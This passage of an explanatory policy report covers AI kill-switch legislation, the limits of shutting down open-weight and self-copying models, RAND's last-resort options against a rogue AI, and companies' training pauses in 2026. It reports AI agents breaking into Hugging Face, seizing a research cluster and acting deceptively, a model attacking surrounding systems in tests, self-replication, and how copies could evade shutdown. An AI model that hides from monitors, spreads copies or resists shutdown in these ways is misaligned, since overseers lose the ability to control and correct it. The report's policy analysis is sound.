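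The bill's four triggers differ greatly in seriousness. One requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage, while another requires only that a system hide an action from a monitor. A coding agent that deleted a line from its own log during ordinary work could meet that second trigger, although Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described the power as one over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over one deleted line, but the Secretary would be the first to decide what was proportionate.

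The reason to include concealment is that a system that hides from its monitors may be preparing something worse, and waiting for ten people to die would defeat the purpose of an early stop. Congress could keep the trigger but limit its use, for example by allowing only temporary measures against a single account or version until someone shows that the danger is greater.

An official could also use the power to punish a company. Anthropic's June shutdown gives grounds for this concern, because it followed a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to consult two other senior officials, but neither could veto the order, and all three serve the same president. The Secretary would also have to report the reasons for the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

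The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and a request that got no response would count as refused. A company could therefore be offline for a week without learning why its request had failed. That is still better than what Anthropic faced in June, when it had no set date for an answer.

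The bill would not have authorised the June order, because that order concerned a user tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack, not a model pursuing a goal of its own. Nor would it have prevented the order, because it amends the Homeland Security Act and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers as they are. An official who found the new procedure inconvenient might still be able to use those powers instead. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's criticism that no coherent legal framework determines when the government should use them, or by what standard.

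An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a US government encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages, and opponents feared that others would exploit it. The comparison applies better to a remote switch that works on many companies' systems at once than to a company's ability to stop its own model, which any well-run service needs anyway. Lieu's bill requires only that companies be able to stop their own models, although the department could write rules that go further.

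The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar argument and calls the scenarios behind the bill science fiction. Its example is an AI that attacks critical infrastructure and locks its operators out of its servers, and parts of that are closer to real events than the label suggests. No AI has brought down air traffic control, but agents had taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters ten days before the article appeared.

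The bill's sponsors reply that the government needs "clear authority and process", in Lieu's words, to shut down a rogue model. Moran says that AI will keep advancing "and it should", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). In PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, he describes the aim as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". The need for a clear process is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the present situation, in which officials improvise with export law. It does not answer the complaint that the bill's triggers are too broad, but the sponsors could address that by amending the triggers.

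The case for giving someone outside the company this power rests largely on incentives. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little reason to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because they would lose money and a competitive advantage by stopping. In the five-developer example, a developer facing a 2% risk would continue even if it had a perfect switch. An outside order would require it to stop, and an order to all five would also remove the fear of falling behind. Under Lieu's bill, however, the Secretary could order only the company that had the incident to act.

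Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass the bill in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies (*AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, so he will have more influence over the agenda if he has to reintroduce the bill.

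## Systems that no single operator can switch off

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to a company that controls the computers a model runs on. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of companies and individuals may be running it, and nobody has a list of them. The same problem arises when copies of a private model end up on machines the developer does not control, whether a customer put them there, a thief stole them or the model copied itself. Shutdown then depends on many people, some of whom may not know they are running a copy or may want to keep it.

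### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send their requests there. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in one evening. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently gives up these options by publishing the weights. Anyone can then copy the weights, share them and run them on a private computer that nobody else can monitor. Deleting the original download does not remove those copies.

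A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, and they may not need to. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others found similar results with earlier open models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Safeguards also barely hindered AISI's tests.

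These results are about people misusing a model, but releasing a model openly also affects the risk of losing control of it. Suppose researchers discover, three months after a model's release, that it starts working against its operators during very long tasks. If the model were closed, its developer could stop it the same day. The developer of an open model could publish a warning and a corrected version, but everyone running the old version would have to decide whether to replace it.

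Open models also have advantages. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and Hugging Face's staff relied on an open model to investigate the July break-in. By September, US policymakers had debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

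### How long closed models stay ahead

The most capable models are still closed, so a dangerous ability usually appears first in a model that its developer can withdraw. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to catch up. It takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

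The delay is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

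All these figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier forum post that compared results on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

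The June order against Fable 5 shows that withdrawing a model may gain little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and less than five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. The Commerce Department could not withdraw those weights by sending a letter. However, the index measures general ability, and officials in June were worried about hacking, where open models take longer to catch up.

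AISI regards the time before open models catch up as a chance for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time only if they hear about a danger early, and California's yearly incident summaries would often arrive after open models had caught up.

### What governments and companies can still limit

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Most users therefore need a company to host the model for them. Even Moonshot, K3's developer, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights allowed other companies to offer K3 too. Each of those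 companies can refuse a customer or drop the model. If they did, private copies would keep running, but most people would find the model much harder to use.

Large-scale computing is also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Two governments therefore have authority over the places where anyone could run a very large number of copies or train an open model much further. Their control over smaller projects is weaker and may weaken further as chips become plentiful. The computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months.

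Developers can also hold back later versions. A downloaded model does not improve unless someone trains it, so it gradually falls behind the models that defenders use. Updates to ordinary software also help by closing holes that a system could use to break in, but they have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

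### One hundred owners

Suppose a dangerous system is running on 100 computers with different owners, one copy on each. The authorities ask every owner to stop it, and each owner has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all the copies stop is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of stopping every copy, each owner would need about a 99.95% chance of complying. With 1,000 owners at 99%, at least one copy would almost certainly keep running.

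Real owners do not decide independently. If four cloud companies each own 25 of the computers, and each company has a 99% chance of complying, the chance of a complete shutdown rises to 96%. But failure is more serious when hosting is concentrated, because a single refusal leaves 25 copies running. The average number of surviving copies is one in both versions.

Other links between owners only do harm. A court might suspend the shutdown order, or a government might tell all the companies in its territory to ignore it. A company that earns money from the system may refuse to comply because a competitor has refused. Someone who stole the model will probably not comply, and a capable system might move its copies to the owners least likely to cooperate.

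A surviving copy matters more if it can multiply. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found no credible threat of self-replication. Zhou and Freeman later reported successful self-replication under simplified conditions. If the number of copies doubles every three days, one survivor becomes 100 again in about 20 days.

A surviving copy that cannot replicate can do only a hundredth of the original work. That may be harmless if the danger came from hundreds of agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but it may still be disastrous if a single copy can help someone make a biological weapon. If the model is open-weight, shutting down the last copy achieves little because anyone can download another. Governments could then aim only to limit how many copies run and what they can access.

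Better defences would make surviving copies of an AI system less important. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, argues that if people could stop even a superintelligent system when it tried to do harm, open models would no longer threaten human existence. On this view, protecting water and power supplies may be a better use of effort than trying to find every last copy. But such defences would have to work against every serious attempt, and nobody has shown that they could.

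### Chips, money and electricity

Sceptics have a good reason to doubt that a large model could stay hidden for long. Even if each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up only half a byte, its weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 18 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 18 chips cost about $1,300 a day. A system with no lawful income would have to steal money, login details or computing time, and its victims might notice.

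Power use makes a large operation much easier to detect than a small one. One copy of a rogue system running on eighteen H100s would draw up to about 13 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a commercial building. Ten thousand copies would draw about 126 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Computing needs therefore limit a rogue system's growth more than its survival. One copy can also serve several agents at once, so even a small installation could do a good deal of work.

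Running a model with a given ability also takes less and less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that trend continues, a model with abilities that require a data centre today could run in someone's home by the end of 2027. By then, defenders would have better models and far more computing power. This is reassuring if the danger is that a rogue system will outwit them, but less so if today's best models are already able to cause a catastrophe.

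### RAND's three last resorts

If a rogue system spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three. It assumes an imminent and catastrophic threat, and covers only options the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. It leaves out cutting power to known data centres. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

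| | Electromagnetic pulse | Worldwide internet shutdown | AI sent against the rogue system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Destroy the electronics it depends on | Stop it from spreading and coordinating | Take its computing power or delete it |
| Reach | About 100,000 square kilometres per explosion at high strength | Most internet traffic, but probably not all | Any computer the AI tool can enter |
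| Collateral damage | Power, communications and computing across whole regions | Finance, public safety, industry and military communications | Less, unless the tool gets out of control |
| Other states | May retaliate with nuclear weapons | Many essential networks and facilities are abroad | The tool would have to enter computers abroad |
| Vermeer's judgement | Probably not viable | Very difficult, and would only contain the system | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

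Nuclear warheads exploding high above the ground would produce an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits, and at its peak could put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, but it weakens with distance. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

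Metal walls without windows reduce the field inside a building to about a tenth, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The electricity grid is more exposed because of its long cables. An attack could therefore leave a data centre running on its generators while the surrounding population lost power. Vermeer warns that the attack might harm people's ability to respond more than it harmed the AI. It would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers. The United States could reduce that risk by consulting them first, but it would then no longer be acting alone.

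One of several ways to shut down much of the internet relies on the companies that run its main networks. They tell each other which addresses each can reach, and if the largest all withdrew that information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.

Governments could instead shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate these servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this the more manageable option, although stored copies of the directory would keep many services working for about a day. A capable AI system might not need the directory, because it could use the numerical addresses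 directly.

Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be close to impossible. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

An internet shutdown might stop new copies from appearing, but it would not remove the existing ones. It would also make the 100 owners in the example harder to reach. People would have to find and delete the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate them, while hospitals, banks and emergency services coped with the disruption.

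The third option would use specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would enter infected machines and delete the rogue system. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers and adapting to the rogue system's resistance. Vermeer doubts that a hunter could be both independent enough to win and restricted enough to stay under human control. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could get into.

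These measures could also interfere with each other. A hunter needs network connections to reach its target and working data centres to run on, so an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse could disable it. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. That order makes sense, but it gives the rogue system time to spread while the tools are running, and a failed tool could leave responders with two systems to stop.

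Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention especially important. This pessimism is partly due to the study's narrow scope, which excludes any response that would require lengthy talks with other countries during the crisis. If governments had planned beforehand, each could order the owners in its own territory to stop their copies on the same day. Some copies might survive, but the rest could be stopped without setting off a nuclear weapon or disconnecting the world's hospitals.

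## Whether AI companies slowed down together in 2026

A dangerous model is easiest to stop before its developer has finished training it, while one company still holds every copy. The leading developers would hold back together at that stage only if something convinced them that the danger was real. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was public, well documented and embarrassing for the whole industry, so the months after it are a fair test of whether such a warning leads developers to hold back together.

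### Do people act on warnings?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only warns people of a possible fire but also lets each person know that everyone else has heard the warning, so nobody feels foolish for getting up. He predicted that no event would serve as such a shared signal for artificial general intelligence before it was too late.

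*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines a more hopeful view. On this view, weaker AI systems will misbehave first, and these warning shots, harmful or alarming incidents short of catastrophe, could move developers and governments to correct course. Carlsmith estimated that if AI systems sought power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage, there was a 40% chance that the problem would grow until humanity permanently lost control, and a 60% chance that people would contain it. But he cautioned that people could recognise a problem and still fail to solve it.

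A warning shot only has to give people evidence, but Yudkowsky's alarm also has to show each of them that the others have seen it and are ready to act. Developers in an assurance game need to know this about each other.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the break-in, wrote in late August that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports. She argued that another jump of the same size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expected leading models to be capable of this within six months. Some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months, and Cotra revised her post to explain the later steps, in which the hidden agents would gradually gain control of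 the company and its future models.

"50% of the way" is a judgement about distance, not a probability, and there is no scale to check it against. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that OpenAI's agents had already set up such an operation after 12 July, but pointed out that public evidence did not rule it out.

Others found the incident reassuring because it did so little harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* attributes a version of this view to the economist Tyler Cowen, and replies that a mild cough can be the first symptom of cancer. The reply is right that the first example of a danger is a poor guide to how bad the worst could be. The post also predicts that the warnings will stop, because a truly superintelligent system would try to avoid giving any.

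### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development. By late August the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to Platformer. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

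None of the letter's signatories promised to stop anything. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, thought the letter's main purpose was to make it common knowledge that each company might stop if the others did. That would make the coordination problem much easier, at least among American companies. Hashim expected the signatories to want work on treaty design, talks with China, and technology for checking that both sides comply.

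The letter came closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than the break-in did, because employees of rival companies could see one another's names on it. However, most of those employees do not decide when a training run starts. The first signatories did not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter through their company accounts.

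### What OpenAI paused

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned run while staff tested their safeguards on smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 39 days after it linked its agents to the break-in. The company was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

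OpenAI also paused because it had found that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that this internal policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. The pause is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that warning shots make companies slow down, and better evidence that a commitment made in advance can do so.

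OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic had made a similar commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. The new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. The two-week pause cannot have produced all of this improvement,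 because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects.

No rival is known to have paused its own training in response. Outsiders also had little way to check the pause. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, but the independent investigation of the break-in did not cover what the company did afterwards. Astral Codex Ten took Altman's account as a sign of sincerity, but promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

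OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of its strongest models for safety work. It made the pause public on 30 November, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report. A pause that rivals learn of two months later may make the company's own models safer, but it cannot reassure those rivals while they are deciding whether to pause too.

### A call to slow down and an agreement to press ahead

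On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents in the break-in had shown a level of misalignment that could be catastrophic in a more capable group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

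Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. Within two days, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed the call, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

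Their support did not lead to an agreement on speed. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and none of its reported terms requires anyone to slow down.

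This was still the broadest joint step of the year, and outside auditors could later help companies verify a slowdown. But the signatories agreed only on how to supervise development, although they had said two weeks earlier that its pace was the problem.

Basu also describes a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the failure before the break-in was partly that executives gave safety too low a priority, and OpenAI's own explanation, that warnings never reached the right people, is incomplete.

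### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

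Anthropic also paused some launches and moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its existing models stayed on sale. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

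OpenAI published its own essay the same day, proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI is not known to have matched Anthropic's delay.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, whom Amodei assigned to verify commitments, are better placed than either commenter to find out. If they published their findings, rivals would not have to rely on Amodei's word.

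| Step | What stopped | What continued | Did rivals match it? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products | None known | Very little |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | Unclear | None known; OpenAI disclosed it in November | Not at the time |
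| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing | All development | Six companies signed | Companies promised outside audits |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model for at least six weeks; some launches | Research, existing products | None known | Perhaps, through embedded evaluators |

### How much time the delay gained

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

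The group's model forecasts progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how they estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate programming. They prefer to measure how much AI already speeds up a company's engineers and extend that trend until AI can replace them. In the model, AI then does more and more of the research, which speeds up progress further. To estimate a policy's effect, the group compares the dates the model produces with and without the policy.

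The delay makes little difference in this model because research does not stop. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff and its existing AI models can keep finding better methods, which the postponed run can then use. The shorter, 14-day waiting period has a larger effect because it would apply to every new AI model. Each one would start helping with research later, and so would the one after it.

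| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days until superintelligence |

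The right-hand column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same model. They point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, and that none of these measures would add nearly that much time.

These figures are uncertain because they depend on one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and the group favours a pause as soon as possible. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate also measures only lost time, whereas Anthropic mainly wanted to use the time. By the end of November the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. If that work prevents someone from stealing a dangerous model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. But a company could do such security work without a delay, so the value of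 the delay depends on how much of the work would otherwise have come too late.

### What stood in the way

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together than alone. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may postpone its own model, but if several agree to postpone theirs, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that Congress should consider arguments against competition itself.

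Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The most secure solution is a law requiring every developer to slow down, since companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies should at least declare that they would stop if all their competitors did, even at the risk of a lawsuit.

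The law is only part of the explanation. Any company could still have paused alone or asked for legislation, and the companies could presumably have asked the White House for legal protection when they met there in September.

AI companies also face pressure from investors and customers. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus included both a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges to slow down worried some businesses that depend on their models. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from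 private investors at the time. Financial pressure did not prevent short delays, but a company with that much at stake has a strong reason not to prolong them.

Some investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge against Amodei's November plan for legislation, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September Sacks had praised the voluntary accord as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility".

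The charge is partly plausible, because a rule that slows everyone down could preserve the leader's advantage, and a rich company can more easily meet requirements for audits and evaluators. But Anthropic's delay sets Anthropic back while leaving its rivals free to catch up, which makes it a poor way to gain an advantage. The terms of a law are better evidence of whether it protects large companies from competition than its supporters' motives are. Rules that apply only to the few companies that train the most capable models will do little to keep small competitors out.

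In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei from the opposite direction. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and others copy it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

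An agreement among American companies to slow down would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees that the American lead is too short for the many years of caution he thinks necessary, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown and, if the talks failed, resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

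### Is it worth pausing alone?

Astral Codex Ten estimates that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%, and calls even that optimistic. The company's researchers would probably move to rivals, cloud providers would sell the computing power to someone else, and the most cautious company would lose its influence over the others.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes a related argument with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it leads and 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance if it didn't change what the others do. But if a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping alone is worthwhile when it has more than a 57% chance of producing one.

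A short delay needs a much smaller chance of bringing the others along. If it lowers Anthropic's 80% to 79% when nobody follows, a chance of just over 6% is enough to make it worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why a company might delay for six weeks but refuse to stop, even if it sincerely wants everyone to slow down.

Small steps can also make larger ones easier. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. Amodei says that companies become much more interested in one of Anthropic's practices when recruits who turned them down for Anthropic tell them it was part of the attraction. A delay that outsiders can verify would also build trust. OpenAI's undisclosed pause in September could not build trust until people knew about it.

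### Which outcome the record resembles

Five of the six companies that signed the accord train frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their conduct in 2026 most resembles "all continue" in the five-developer model. Two are known to have paused part of their work, but both kept developing more capable models in the meantime. Developers in the five-developer model can only continue or stop, so the pauses are closer to *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams stay in the race but choose how much care to take.

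In the example with a 6% risk per developer, once two developers have firmly stopped, stopping is the better choice for the other three. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been those two, but OpenAI's known pauses fell between July and September, and Anthropic's began in November. Both companies had also made clear that they meant to resume. Google, Meta and xAI therefore never had to decide what to do while two leading rivals were paused at the same time.

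It is harder to tell whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Their leaders support a joint slowdown, but developers in either game would prefer everyone stopping to everyone continuing. Amodei has estimated the total risk, but which game they are in depends on how much of that risk each developer adds. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down would need penalties, which the White House accord does not have.

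In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits longer, its rivals will have their first chance to delay a comparable run while a leading competitor is publicly delaying its own.

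## When the dangerous system is in another country

American AI companies can ask their own government for a law that slows them all down. Other governments have no authority over those companies' training runs and could shut down only the copies of a model that run inside their own borders. In September 2026 the British government rejected a legal power to do so.

### Britain's refusal of a kill switch

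Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, had proposed the power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Eleven other members backed it, from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and no party. As Sobel (2026) set out in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a cabinet minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it runs, with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

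- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
- An AI system in a data centre caused this or contributed to it.
- The result is a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

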